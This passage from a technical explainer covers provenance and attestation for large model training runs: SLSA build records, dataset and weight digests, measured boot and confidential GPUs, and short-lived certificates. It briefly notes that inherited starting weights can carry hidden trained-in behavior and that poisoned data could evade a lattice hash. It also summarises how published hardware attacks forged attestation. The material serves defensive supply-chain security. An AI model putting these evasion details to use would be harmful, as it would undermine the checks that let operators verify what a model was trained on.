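When the engineer lowers the learning rate through a reviewed commit on day 20, the external parameters still name the same repository and branch. Only the commit changes, and anyone with access to the repository can compare the two commits and see the one-line difference. The 18 restarts after failures don't need a new commit because the file hasn't changed.

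Training teams often assemble their settings with a script on a researcher's laptop. The script combines several files, applies any command-line options and sends the result to the cluster. The control plane receives only the finished configuration and can't trace it to its sources. Under SLSA, the script's work would count as a separate build, which is hard to secure on a workstation. The preferred solution in SLSA is for the platform to read the configuration file directly from version control. For release runs, the platform should also reject command-line settings. If it accepts them, they are external parameters and the provenance has to list them.

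Some changes could reach the program without a restart, through a settings service in the control plane. The format handles these poorly. Under SLSA, messages between a build and its control plane are not expected to affect the build's definition, and any that do should be listed as dependencies. But the isolation rules classify a person's intervention as an external parameter. Restarting from a commit avoids this conflict.

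A commit shows what changed, but not whether anybody reviewed it. The Source track records this in source provenance, an attestation of how a revision was created and what checks applied to it. Source L2 focuses on keeping a history and provenance for each revision. L3 adds technical controls that the repository enforces continuously, and L4 adds review by a second person. The build provenance contains the commit's digest, and the source provenance has the same digest as its subject, so a verifier can match the two. For day 20, the verifier could then confirm that two people had agreed to the lower learning rate.

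This works only if the settings file is specific. A line that selects "the latest dataset" could pass review on day 1 and refer to different data by day 41.

### What the dependency list can leave out

The JSON example omits the container image, and a reader couldn't tell that from the statement alone. The platform could still be at L3, because the list of dependencies only has to be best effort.

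*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of information that a training record should contain. The table shows where each would go in SLSA's format and how much of it L3 guarantees.

| What the record should contain | Where it goes in SLSA's format | What L3 guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Data: names, versions or digests, and sampling rules | externalParameters or resolvedDependencies | Only what the job request specifies |
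| Code: scripts, configuration and commits | Repository in externalParameters, commit in resolvedDependencies | The repository, but the commit only if the request specifies it |
| Environment: container image and library versions | resolvedDependencies | Nothing, unless the request specifies it |
| Settings: optimizer, learning rate, batch size, random seeds | Settings file in the repository, or externalParameters | Only values that the tenant passed in |
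| Hardware: type of GPU and driver versions | internalParameters | Nothing |
| The run: times, digests of the log and the output | metadata, byproducts and subject | The digest of the output |

Tan and colleagues write that frameworks such as SLSA "largely overlook" data lineage. This fairly describes SLSA's requirements. The provenance format can record the data, but a platform may leave it out.

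Starting weights are even easier to miss. A training program can download another company's model at startup and continue training from it. If neither the request nor the dependency list mentions that model, the provenance looks just like that of a model trained from scratch. The starting weights may determine most of the new model's behavior, including any hidden behavior somebody trained into them.

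In-toto's Go library accepts a dependency entry that has at least one of a name, an address or a digest, so an incomplete entry with only the name "training-data" is valid.

Version 1.0 of the format removed a field in which the platform stated whether its lists were complete. A verifier now has to find this out from the documentation that the builder's identifier points to, which should explain how accurate and complete each field is. A company could promise there that its release platform always lists the commit, the image, the dataset and the starting weights, and enforce the promise by rejecting job requests that leave any of them out. This would make them all external parameters, which goes against SLSA's advice to keep the parameters few and simple, but four or five extra values seem worth checking for a run that costs millions of dollars.

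### Identifying a large dataset by digest

A papertrim release is one small file with one digest. Suppose the invented run's dataset is 60 terabytes in 60,000 files. Computing one digest over all of it in sequence would take almost 17 hours at one gigabyte per second, and changing a single file would mean recomputing the whole digest.

A manifest avoids this. Each machine computes digests for its share of the files, which takes about eight minutes with 128 machines, and the control plane lists the digests in a fixed order. At 100 bytes per file, the manifest is six megabytes. When the team removes the corrupt files on day 41, it deletes their lines and computes a new digest of the manifest in a fraction of a second.

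**A hash tree**, also called a Merkle tree, is useful when a company doesn't want to reveal the whole list of files. The platform hashes every file, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one digest remains, which takes 16 rounds for 60,000 files. To show that a particular file was in the dataset, the company provides the file and 16 digests, about 500 bytes of them. A verifier combines these and checks that the result matches the digest in the provenance, without learning anything readable about the other files.

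Both methods need the complete dataset in advance, and both depend on its order. Training programs shuffle their data and often mix several sources. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, use a method called lattice hashing, in which order doesn't matter. It turns each example *x* into a row of 32 numbers, *h(x)*, and adds up the rows:

D = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ), with each of the 32 sums taken modulo 65,536

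"Modulo 65,536" means that each sum returns to zero when it reaches that number. Because addition gives the same result in any order, the program can keep a running total for each data provider as shuffled batches arrive. After one full pass through the data, each total should equal the digest the provider signed. The team can also remove an example by subtracting its row.

Addition makes the digest less secure. If somebody inserts 65,536 copies of the same poisoned example, every sum wraps around to its original value and D doesn't change. Recording the number of examples next to the digest would reveal this. With more effort, an attacker could search for a set of different examples that cancel out, and 32 numbers are probably too few to rule that out.

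Comparing totals also catches errors late when training language models, which often see most of their data only once. The totals aren't complete until the end of the pass, so a mismatch could show up on day 60, after the model has trained on the wrong data. Checking each file against a manifest catches the problem before the job reads the file. And since Gan and Ghodsi compute the totals inside the training job, a verifier has to trust the job to report them correctly.

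If data arrives as a stream during the run, nobody can know its digest when the run starts. The storage service can keep a running digest by hashing each new batch together with the previous result, which records the order of the batches as well as their contents. At the end of a segment, the control plane can list the latest digest as a dependency. This record is useful afterwards, but a verifier has no expected value to compare it with. In advance, the verifier can check only the external parameters, such as the address of the stream and the rules for filtering it.

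### Identifying weights that are spread over many files

In practice, the final weights would be split across many files, not stored in the single file assumed so far. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) reports that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes. At that size, an 810-gigabyte model would need 41 files.

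Listing all 41 files as subjects of the statement is the simplest approach, but in-toto matches each file separately and by digest alone. A verifier that checks the files one at a time would accept a folder with two files swapped or one missing, because every file it checks is genuine. Signing each file separately has a similar problem, and Red Hat warns that it would let users "mix and match" files from different versions.

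The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends one signed manifest for the whole model. According to its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a model's producer can hash the files in parallel and, for extremely large files, hash portions separately. A single digest then represents the complete list, and other documents, including SLSA provenance, can refer to the model by that digest. The verifier accepts the model only if every listed file matches. The manifest should also cover the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. The OpenSSF format introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists both.

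The safest choice is to make the manifest an ordinary file and use its SHA-256 digest, as in the JSON example. The in-toto library has no name for the digest of a hash tree or a lattice hash. If the verifier supports none of the digest algorithms in an entry, the subject counts as not matching.

File digests are also limited in training because they depend on how the program divides a checkpoint into files, usually according to the number of machines. If the run moved from 128 machines to 120 and saved the same weights again, all the file digests would differ. Digests for each layer of the model avoid this because they depend on the weights, not the file layout. They also show which layers changed when a team retrains only part of a model. Gan and Ghodsi compute them alongside a digest for the whole model.

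Converting the weights to a release format also changes the file digests. SLSA would treat the conversion as another build, with the last checkpoint as its input. If nobody writes provenance for that build, the released files match no statement and can't be traced back to the chain of 21 statements.

### What the format cannot express

Even a careful chain of statements leaves out a good deal of what happens in training.

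The format records inputs and outputs, but not how the program used them. A listed dataset may have supplied half the examples or none. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), provenance can establish which datasets were eligible, but showing which batches and weight updates the run actually used requires a separate proof.

The SLSA provenance format cannot record that something was absent. A company may want to show that it didn't train on a certain book, but a list without the book only shows that nobody listed it. The nearest substitute is to train on a platform that blocks every undeclared source and documents this under its identifier. The verifier then relies on the platform rather than on anything in the statement.

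The format also has no field for when an input took effect, only for when the build started and finished. This is the main reason a change in the middle of a segment fits the format so badly.

A company can put some of the missing details in a second attestation about the same weights, using its own predicate. SLSA allows any number of attestations per artifact and suggests creating a new predicate when no existing one fits. A training predicate could list the changes in order, with the reasons for them and the share of each dataset. Other people's tools wouldn't support it at first, and it wouldn't count toward a SLSA level, but it could still be the most useful document for an engineer who wants to know a year later why the error fell after day 20.

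## Attesting build images and machines: the draft Build Environment track

SLSA provenance identifies the platform that ran a build but contains no evidence about the state of that platform's machines. The Build track assumes the build environment is trustworthy and, according to SLSA's *Build Environment track*, has no requirements for verifying it. If somebody altered the disk image from which every build starts after the platform had passed its assessment, the provenance would look the same as before.

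The draft Build Environment (BuildEnv) track is meant to close that gap. It would require signed evidence of which image a build environment started from and, at the highest level, of the state of the machine it runs on.

### Measurements and quotes

A measurement is a digest of a component, such as a program or a settings file. When a computer starts, its firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. In a measured boot, each stage measures the next before running it.

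The measurements go to a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Software can't write whatever it likes into the TPM's registers. It can only submit a measurement *m*, and the TPM then replaces the register's old value *r* with a digest of the two joined together:

r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

The final value depends on every component and on their order. A malicious bootloader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware submitted it before the bootloader ran. Finding further measurements that would bring the register back to the expected value is computationally infeasible.

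A quote is a signed copy of the register values. The verifier usually supplies a random number for the TPM to include, so that nobody can reuse an old quote. The verifier then compares the register values with reference values from a known good system. Secure Boot, a related feature, blocks boot components that lack an approved signature rather than recording them.

In a cloud data center, many virtual machines (VMs) share one physical machine. The hypervisor, the program that runs them, gives each VM a software-based virtual TPM, whose quotes are only as reliable as the hypervisor. A trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, reduces this dependence. The processor encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor doesn't have and signs the VM's initial measurements with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. A VM protected this way is called a confidential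 VM.

Matching measurements show that the machine booted the expected files, but not that the files are harmless. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, point out that the check would pass even if a vendor supplied the reference value of a malicious program. If the image is reproducible, outsiders can rebuild it from source and calculate the reference values themselves.

### From the image to the finished build

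Suppose papertrim's build service rents its VMs from a cloud provider. A proposed rewrite of SLSA's *Build Environment track* from spring 2026 divides the process into more stages than the published draft. At BuildEnv L2, the release of version 2.4.0 would go as follows:

1. The service creates a disk image with an operating system, build tools and a build agent, the program that takes instructions from the control plane and runs the tenant's steps. The service builds this image on a platform that meets Build L3 and signs its reference values.
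2. The control plane verifies the image's provenance and asks the provider's hypervisor to boot a VM from it. The hypervisor checks the components against their reference values as they load, and the virtual TPM records them.
3. The build agent obtains a quote. The control plane verifies it and admits the VM to a pool of environments that are waiting for work.
4. When the volunteers start the release, the control plane picks a VM from the pool. The agent signs a statement that links the VM's boot evidence to this build's identifier, and the control plane verifies the statement before it dispatches the build.
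5. Papertrim's build steps run.

Verifying only the image's provenance would leave time for an attack between the check and the build. An attacker with a stolen administrator's password could leave the image untouched and tamper with the firmware while the VM boots. The check at admission should catch this. The check at dispatch relies on the same boot evidence, so the link to the build would still be valid if an attacker changed a program while the VM waited in the pool.

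The table shows how the levels differ.

| Stage | BuildEnv L1 | BuildEnv L2 | BuildEnv L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image creation | The image has Build L2 provenance | The image has Build L3 provenance and signed reference values | Same as L2 |
| Before boot | The platform verifies the image's provenance | Same as L1 | Same as L1 |
| Boot | No check | The hypervisor checks and measures the image's components | Trusted hardware also measures the hypervisor |
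| Admission | No check | The control plane verifies the boot evidence and the build agent | Same as L2 |
| Dispatch | No check | The control plane verifies the link between the boot evidence and the build | The link also covers the hardware's evidence |
| Execution | No check | No check | No new measurements, but a confidential VM keeps the hypervisor out of its memory |
| Whom a verifier still has to trust | Everyone who runs the build platform or the machines under it | The cloud provider, the control plane, the build agent and the software in the image | The chip manufacturer, the control plane, the build agent and the software in the image |

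The names are easy to mix up, since a platform has to meet Build L3 before it can reach BuildEnv L2.

It's unclear how much protection L3 guarantees while the build runs. The published draft states that L3 requires a confidential VM in practice and provides evidence of "continuous integrity" for the environment's whole lifetime. But its formal requirements also accept an ordinary TPM, which measures the host but doesn't encrypt memory. The proposed rewrite strongly recommends a trusted execution environment without requiring one. A verifier who wants memory encryption would therefore have to ask for it separately. Even a confidential VM may not completely exclude the cloud provider, because some providers run their own component inside it.

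Attested builds of ordinary software already exist. *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds* (Arni, 2025) describes what may be the first to use the package manager Nix, at the build company garnix. According to Arni, full root access to garnix's systems or its cloud provider's is not enough by itself to forge the attestation.

### Where the draft stands

BuildEnv isn't part of any approved version of SLSA, and its published text has changed little. The draft that was online in March 2025 already used the current names for the levels.

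The spring 2026 rewrite would make several changes besides the admission stage. The published draft requires L2 to measure the image's bootloader, kernel, build agent and root filesystem (the operating system's main set of files), while the rewrite would let each platform decide which parts to measure. The rewrite would also fix a contradiction in the published draft, where the summary of L2 includes protection against tampering through the control plane but a later note treats the control plane as trusted.

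The rewrite's most useful change is to L3, which would require the build's own provenance to include the results of the environment checks, so a verifier would find them in a document it already reads. A second rewrite of SLSA's *Build Environment Track* from the same period is mainly editorial and still has placeholders for the intended audience.

Neither rewrite had replaced the published text by early October. In late November SLSA still described the requirements as "subject to significant change". The project publishes a candidate and gives the community two weeks to review it before approving a version, as it did for v1.2 (SLSA, 2025). A company that claims a BuildEnv level today should therefore specify which draft it means.

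### What the draft doesn't cover

At every level, a verifier has to trust the build agent, which collects the evidence, and the control plane, which checks it. An attacker who took over the control plane could approve a machine that failed the check. A platform may let tenants send the quotes to an outside verifier, but this wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the control plane also sends the environment its build instructions.

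The rewrite also puts the removal of back doors into the environment, such as SSH logins, out of scope. If an engineer logs in to a training machine on day 23, the boot evidence is the same as if nobody had. Build L3 still requires the platform to record that session, but BuildEnv adds no evidence that the platform did so. Cloud providers' maintenance tools can also give administrators a way into a VM. At BuildEnv L2, the image's producer is responsible for disabling these tools.

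The draft track does not cover vulnerabilities in the image's legitimate software or physical attacks on the machines. Measuring the environment again during a build is only an idea for a possible BuildEnv L4.

### Boot evidence in a 60-day run

If papertrim's VM waited in the pool for an hour before its five-minute build, the boot evidence would be just over an hour old when the build finished. If each of the 18 failures in the invented training run removed a different original machine, the other 110 would still be running on day 60 with boot evidence from day 1.

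If a new quote were requested on day 60, the random number would show that the signature is recent, but the registers would still hold the measurements from boot, plus anything that software had submitted since. A training program is usually in a container that the machine loads after booting. Unless the build agent measures the container before starting it, the quote doesn't cover even the original program. It also doesn't cover changes that the program later makes with its root access.

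The team could limit the age of the evidence by rebooting all the machines from the measured image at every restart. If each reboot took ten minutes, rebooting at all 20 restarts would take 3.3 hours, or about 0.2% of the run. No evidence would then be much older than the current segment, and segments last just under three days on average. Rebooting would also remove malicious programs that exist only in memory.

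Making the boot evidence cover more of what happens later would be better still. The company could put the training program in the image, make the image's files read-only, have the kernel check them against known digests whenever it reads them, and give nobody root access. A quote from day 1 would then be fairly good evidence about day 60, unless somebody had exploited a vulnerability in the meantime. This setup would be less flexible, because each code change would need a new image and engineers couldn't log in to repair anything. That seems acceptable for a release run, where code changes should go through a reviewed commit and a restart anyway.

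Reference values also go out of date. If a processor manufacturer fixes a security flaw on day 30, firmware that was up to date on day 1 no longer is. A verifier who checks the quotes after the run has to decide whether to use the reference values from the start of the run or the current ones. Using the current ones would fail an honest team that didn't stop to update, so the company and its verifier should agree on a rule beforehand.

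When a spare machine joins a training run on day 23, the control plane has to verify its boot evidence and link it to the run, even if other machines have already passed. The draft explains how to link one environment to one build, but for builds spread over several machines, SLSA has so far published only the heading "Considerations for Distributed Builds" and the word "TODO".

This is a serious gap for training. A verifier would need 128 links at any one time, plus a signed list of the machines that took part in each segment. Without the list, the verifier could check 128 valid quotes and miss a 129th machine that also contributed weight updates. The control plane could write this list, since it assigns the machines. It could also withhold a machine's credentials for joining the run until the machine passes verification.

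### Bare-metal clusters

Many training clusters are bare metal, meaning that jobs run directly on the physical machines without a hypervisor. Every BuildEnv level above L0 currently requires a hosted build platform, and the draft leaves bare metal to a future version. A company's own cluster can be "hosted" in SLSA's sense, but without a hypervisor it has nothing to provide the virtual TPM expected at L2.

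A bare-metal cluster can still use much of the underlying technology. Servers commonly have a physical TPM, so the company can measure each machine's boot and compare the TPM's quotes with reference values before starting a job. A changed measurement at the next boot could also reveal that an earlier job had altered the machine's main firmware, which reinstalling the operating system wouldn't fix. Other firmware, such as that of the network cards, may go unmeasured.

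This work would not earn the company a BuildEnv level, but it would still be worth doing, especially since the requirements may change. It would not protect the run from the machines' administrators, because memory encryption such as TDX and SEV-SNP works only for VMs.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

A confidential VM protects the memory attached to the processor, but most of a training run's data is on the GPUs. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its H100 chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 needs a processor with its own trusted execution environment, and all commands and data sent between the two are encrypted. The H100 does not encrypt the data in its memory or traffic over NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts both.

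The evidence then has two parts, a quote for the VM and an attestation report for each GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after the whole chain of evidence has passed. For the invented run, a verifier would have to check 128 quotes and 1,024 GPU reports at the first start. Repeating this at all 21 starts would mean checking about 24,000 documents in total, which software can manage.

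These reports would show that genuine GPUs were running in the protected mode with known firmware, but not which calculations the GPUs performed. To determine the calculations, a verifier would have to rely on the measured image and on whatever prevented people from changing the program afterwards.

The most relevant performance figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, trained models on eight B200 GPUs in one machine, with and without the protection. In the table, a dense model uses all its weights on every piece of text, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

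| Model | Time per training step without protection | Time per step with protection | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Dense, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture-of-experts, about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

All of the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs, while the calculations ran at normal speed. This makes training a harder case than serving a finished model, where Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of about 1–3% with a good configuration and 30–40% with a bad one. Other published tests cover less hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), for example, measures how well a single GPU serves two models.

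A 10–13% slowdown across the whole hypothetical run would add six to eight days and about 150,000 to 190,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra time would cost roughly $300,000 to $380,000, which a company might well pay to protect a valuable model.

But the real slowdown could be much larger, because the run uses 128 machines and these measurements cover only one. Training clusters usually let a GPU exchange data with the network directly. The protected mode blocks this, so data sent to a GPU in another machine has to pass through both machines' processors. The encrypted channel between a processor and a GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second. If a GPU could otherwise send 50 gigabytes per second to the network, its traffic would slow to a fifth of that speed. The effect on the run would depend on how much communication the training program can do while the GPUs are calculating.

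A standard called TDISP may eventually let network cards and GPUs join the protected VM directly, which would remove the detour. The hardware and software that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. Until such support is available, protecting all 1,024 GPUs in a tightly connected run is probably impractical, although protecting a smaller job, such as fine-tuning on one machine, is quite feasible.

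The protection also makes tuning harder. Nvidia disables detailed GPU profiling and the usual timing functions in this mode because both could leak information. Engineers lose some of the tools they use to speed up training, and software that tunes GPU kernels can choose badly unless somebody changes how it measures time.

### Attacks on the trusted hardware

The signatures on this evidence are only as trustworthy as the hardware that protects the keys, and researchers have broken that protection more than once. The BadRAM attack, published in December 2024, used about $10 of equipment to make a memory module misreport its size. The processor then treated two addresses for the same memory location as separate locations. This broke SEV-SNP's attestation, so a VM with a backdoor could pass as a clean one. AMD released firmware updates in response.

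TEE.fail, from October 2025, was worse for attestation in general. The researchers placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. They used this traffic to recover an attestation key from an up-to-date Intel server. With the key, they could forge TDX quotes and defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's evidence to show that a GPU is attached to a protected VM. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products.

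BuildEnv excludes physical attacks too. This is reasonable for most companies, which worry more about remote intruders or administrators without access to the data center. For a regulator who suspects the company itself, physical attacks are the most important case, because the company owns the machines and can open them at any time. To rely on hardware evidence, the regulator would need some control over the building, such as inspections or tamper-evident seals on the servers.

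## Short-lived certificates and machine identity in jobs that run for months

Papertrim's build takes five minutes, so a credential the platform issues at the start lasts the whole build. The invented training run lasts 60 days, and the credentials that platforms issue to jobs often expire within an hour. Expiry barely affects signing, which takes only a moment, but it matters more for the 128 machines, which have to prove their identity throughout the run. It also becomes unclear what an identity refers to after thousands of renewals.

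### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore's "keyless" signing, which GitHub's attestations rely on, does use a private key, but the signer needs it only briefly. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* and Sigstore's *Security model* describe what happens when a program exchanges its identity token for a Fulcio certificate:

1. The program creates a key pair in memory and sends Fulcio the public key with the token. It also signs the identity named in the token, which proves that it holds the matching private key.
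2. Fulcio checks the token and the signature, then submits a preliminary certificate to a public log of certificates. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include it, and Fulcio adds this promise to the final certificate.
3. The program signs the artifact and records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a separate public log. It no longer needs the private key.

Fulcio's certificates are valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. A verifier doesn't need the certificate to be valid today, only at the time of signing:

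time of issue ≤ time of signing ≤ time of expiry

If the platform signs papertrim 2.4.0 at 14:03 with a certificate valid from 14:00 to 14:10, the signature can still pass verification in 2031. Traditional signing certificates last for years. According to Sigstore, their owners have to protect the private key all that time and re-sign every artifact before the certificate expires.

A ten-minute certificate lasts long enough to sign a model's digest, but computing the digest of an 810-gigabyte model takes about 15 minutes. The program should therefore compute the digest before it requests the certificate.

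### What the timestamp and the logs add

The verifier can't rely on the signer to report the time of signing. Someone who copied the private key could sign a doctored file a year later and backdate the signature. To prevent this, an independent timestamp authority signs a statement that the signature existed at a particular time.

According to Sigstore, the first version of Rekor used its own clock, and someone could have changed a recorded time without being detected. Version 2 relies on a separate authority for timestamps. The signing tool in NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* will not sign to the new log without a timestamp from that kind of authority.

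The logs help people discover misuse, such as a certificate that a thief obtained with a stolen token. Verifiers must reject certificates that aren't in the log, so the thief has to leave a public entry.

Somebody still has to look for that entry, because Fulcio doesn't monitor the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that notifies maintainers of new signatures for their packages. Papertrim's volunteers would get the alert only after the thief had signed something, but they could still withdraw the release.

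A company that wants to keep a training run private can operate its own copy of Fulcio, with private logs. Only its employees could then spot a false entry, unless the company gave an outside auditor access.

### How often to sign during the run

The control plane can request a certificate whenever it has something to sign, so a 60-day run needs far fewer than the 8,640 ten-minute certificates it would take to cover every moment. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.

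The table compares the choices. The last column shows how much of the control plane's record an intruder could rewrite before it was signed.

| When the control plane signs | Certificates | What the signatures prove | Record still open to rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1 | The final weights and the record of the run existed on day 60 | Up to 60 days |
| After each segment | 21 | Each segment's record existed soon after the segment ended | Just under 3 days on average |
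| At each hourly checkpoint | About 1,440 | Each checkpoint existed by the hour in its timestamp | Up to an hour |
| Every ten minutes | 8,640 | The same for checkpoints, plus the state of the logs every ten minutes | Up to ten minutes for logs |

Signing after each segment fits the chain of 21 statements, which the control plane has to sign anyway. Signing every hour would add very little work and would fix the digests before a verifier chose which hours to replay.

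A timestamp proves that a checkpoint existed by a certain time, but not that the run had just produced it. A company could prepare a false history in advance and sign one piece of it every hour.

If a signing attempt fails, the control plane can request a new token and certificate and try again while training continues, with a later timestamp as the only lasting effect.

### Identities for the machines

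Training machines also need credentials to read data, save checkpoints and connect to each other. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving programs names and credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. A SPIFFE ID is a name made up of an organization's domain and a path, such as example.com/release-run. A program proves its ID with an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), which is either a certificate or a signed token.

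For the invented run, SPIRE would work as follows:

1. An administrator creates a registration entry on the SPIRE server. The entry ties the SPIFFE ID to a list of conditions, such as a particular container image.
2. A SPIRE agent on each machine proves to the server which machine it is on. It can use a cloud provider's identity document or a key in the machine's TPM, for example.
3. When the training program asks for a credential, the agent inspects the program. It can look up the container image, the user account or the job's details in Slurm, a widely used cluster scheduler.
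4. If the program meets every condition in the entry, it receives an SVID.
5. The agent replaces the certificate before it expires.

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* lists default lifetimes of one hour for certificates and five minutes for tokens. The *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* says the agent normally renews a certificate halfway through its lifetime. At the default, that makes 2,880 renewals per machine over 60 days, or 368,640 for all 128 machines. The agents' own certificates have the same default lifetime, which doubles the total.

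The server can easily handle this. Its default limit is 500 certificate signings per second from each network address, while the run needs only 256 every half hour, including the agents' certificates.

SPIRE also works with Sigstore, because Fulcio can issue a certificate to a SPIFFE ID. The job could use such a certificate to sign its own loss curve.

### What a failed renewal costs

A single failed renewal does no harm, because the old certificate is valid for another half hour. By default, the agent retries after about five seconds and then waits longer each time, up to about four minutes, so it can make roughly 15 attempts before the certificate expires.

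If the server is down for longer, the storage service may refuse the machine's next request. Open connections might survive, depending on the software. But the machines work in lockstep, so one machine that can't get its next batch of data could stop all 1,024 GPUs.

Restarting from an hourly checkpoint would repeat half an hour of work on average, or 512 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $1,000, plus the cost of the recovery time. If one in 100,000 of the 368,640 renewals forced a restart, the run would have about four failures on top of its 18. At one in a million, it would probably have no additional ones.

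A server outage is more serious because it affects every machine. Once the certificates expire, each idle hour costs about $2,000. SPIRE's availability target setting helps by making the agent renew a certificate while it still has a chosen amount of time left, at least 24 hours. SPIRE guarantees this only if the certificate's lifetime is at least 12 hours longer than the target. A 36-hour certificate, renewed every 12 hours, would therefore cover a day-long outage and need only 15,360 renewals across the cluster.

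However, a thief could use a stolen certificate for up to 36 hours instead of one. The company would also have to extend the life of the server's signing key, which is 24 hours by default, because a certificate shouldn't outlast the key that signed it. The setting doesn't apply to tokens, so a job would still need a working server when it signs with Sigstore.

An agent that stays offline too long may no longer recognize the server's current keys. By default it can't restore trust automatically, so an administrator has to do it. This could delay a restart if the spare machines have been switched off for weeks.

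A certificate lifetime of several hours seems a reasonable compromise for a run like this one. With eight-hour certificates, an outage could last about four hours before any machine lost access.

### The npm flaw that let a name outlive its repository

A credential issued minutes ago can still rest on an outdated decision about whom to trust. In 2026 the security company Bloom Security found this problem in npm's trusted publishing.

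A maintainer who sets up trusted publishing tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. GitHub gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token. But *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that npm recorded only the repository's name. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could often claim the old name. They could then add a workflow file with the right filename and publish new versions of the package without stealing any credential.

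Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages and carried out the full attack on a package of its own. The malicious release would have valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. A verifier that still expected the maintainer's old repository name would accept the release, because the attacker's repository now has that name.

The flaw affected only repositories that had never published the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). After the first successful release, npm also checked the permanent number. The exposed packages therefore had permissions that somebody had set up but never used. Zorz reports that nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

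Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires unless the project publishes through it within two days. The first release ties the configuration to the repository's "immutable identity", according to npm's *trusted publishers*. This shortens the period of risk from years to 48 hours. For CircleCI, another build service, npm asks for permanent identifiers from the start, which is a cleaner solution.

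GitHub had already recognized the same danger for cloud accounts. In April, GitHub (2026) announced that repositories created after 18 June would have permanent numbers in the main identity field of their tokens. Older repositories keep the name-only format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

However, a permanent number doesn't show that the code is unchanged. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* describes an attack on 1 June that put a credential-stealing worm into more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. The attacker used a maintainer's account to push a counterfeit release workflow to temporary branches. The packages came from the right repository and had valid provenance, but the workflow's contents had changed. npm's settings identify a workflow by its filename and have no field for the branch.

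If a company reuses the name "release-run" on its training cluster and leaves the old registration entry in place, a later experiment that meets the entry's conditions can receive the release identity. The company should give each run a number that it never reuses and delete the entry when the run ends. SPIRE can remove entries on a set date, but its documentation warns that this is "not a security feature".

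### What makes it the same job on day 60

By day 60, the hypothetical run has restarted 20 times, replaced some of its machines, and changed its learning rate and dataset. Whether its identity should stay the same depends on what the company ties it to.

| Identity tied to | Lower learning rate on day 20 | Replacement machine | Altered training program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job name | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
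| Digest of the container image | Changes only if the settings are in the image | Stays the same | Changes if the alteration is in the image |
| Fresh attestation at each start | Stays the same if the policy allows the new setting | Stays the same if the machine passes the check | The control plane refuses it if the check covers the alteration |

The job name is the most convenient choice because the storage permissions never need updating. It shows who is responsible for the run but almost nothing about what is running. Anyone who can start a job under that name can use its permissions.

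An image digest is much more specific. If the team changes the training code, it has to build a new image, and somebody has to update the registration entry before the run can resume. This extra step is useful for a release run. But the digest doesn't cover a settings file that the program reads from outside the image, or changes made in memory after the program starts.

**Fresh attestation** means checking the machine's boot evidence, image and settings before issuing a credential. The control plane would have to check 128 machines at the start of each of the 21 segments, or 2,688 checks in total. It could also repeat the check at each of the 368,640 renewals, but this would add little because the boot evidence usually wouldn't change in the half hour between renewals.

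SPIRE can renew a program's certificate without inspecting the program again. It inspects the program when the program connects to the agent, and the agent can then send new certificates over the same connection. An average segment has about 137 renewals per machine, and all of them could rely on one inspection. That inspection also depends on the agent, which a training program with root access could alter.

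A credential shows only that a program may act for this run now. It cannot establish that the final weights came from the run the company approved on day 1, because a program with the right name and image could load a checkpoint from a different run. The provenance has to establish that by recording the digest of the checkpoint from which each segment starts.

The company could therefore combine the three methods. The SPIFFE ID would contain the run's permanent number, the registration entry would require an approved image, and the control plane would check every machine at each start. The ID would stay the same for 60 days while the conditions for using it changed through review.

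### Key rotation and revocation

By default, a SPIRE server's signing key lasts 24 hours, so the run would outlast at least 60 such keys. SPIRE sends the new public keys to the agents automatically. The frequent key changes limit the damage from a stolen signing key, but they make SVIDs a poor way to sign lasting records. A verifier checking a day 1 signature a year later would need proof of when the job signed and a public key that the cluster had long stopped using.

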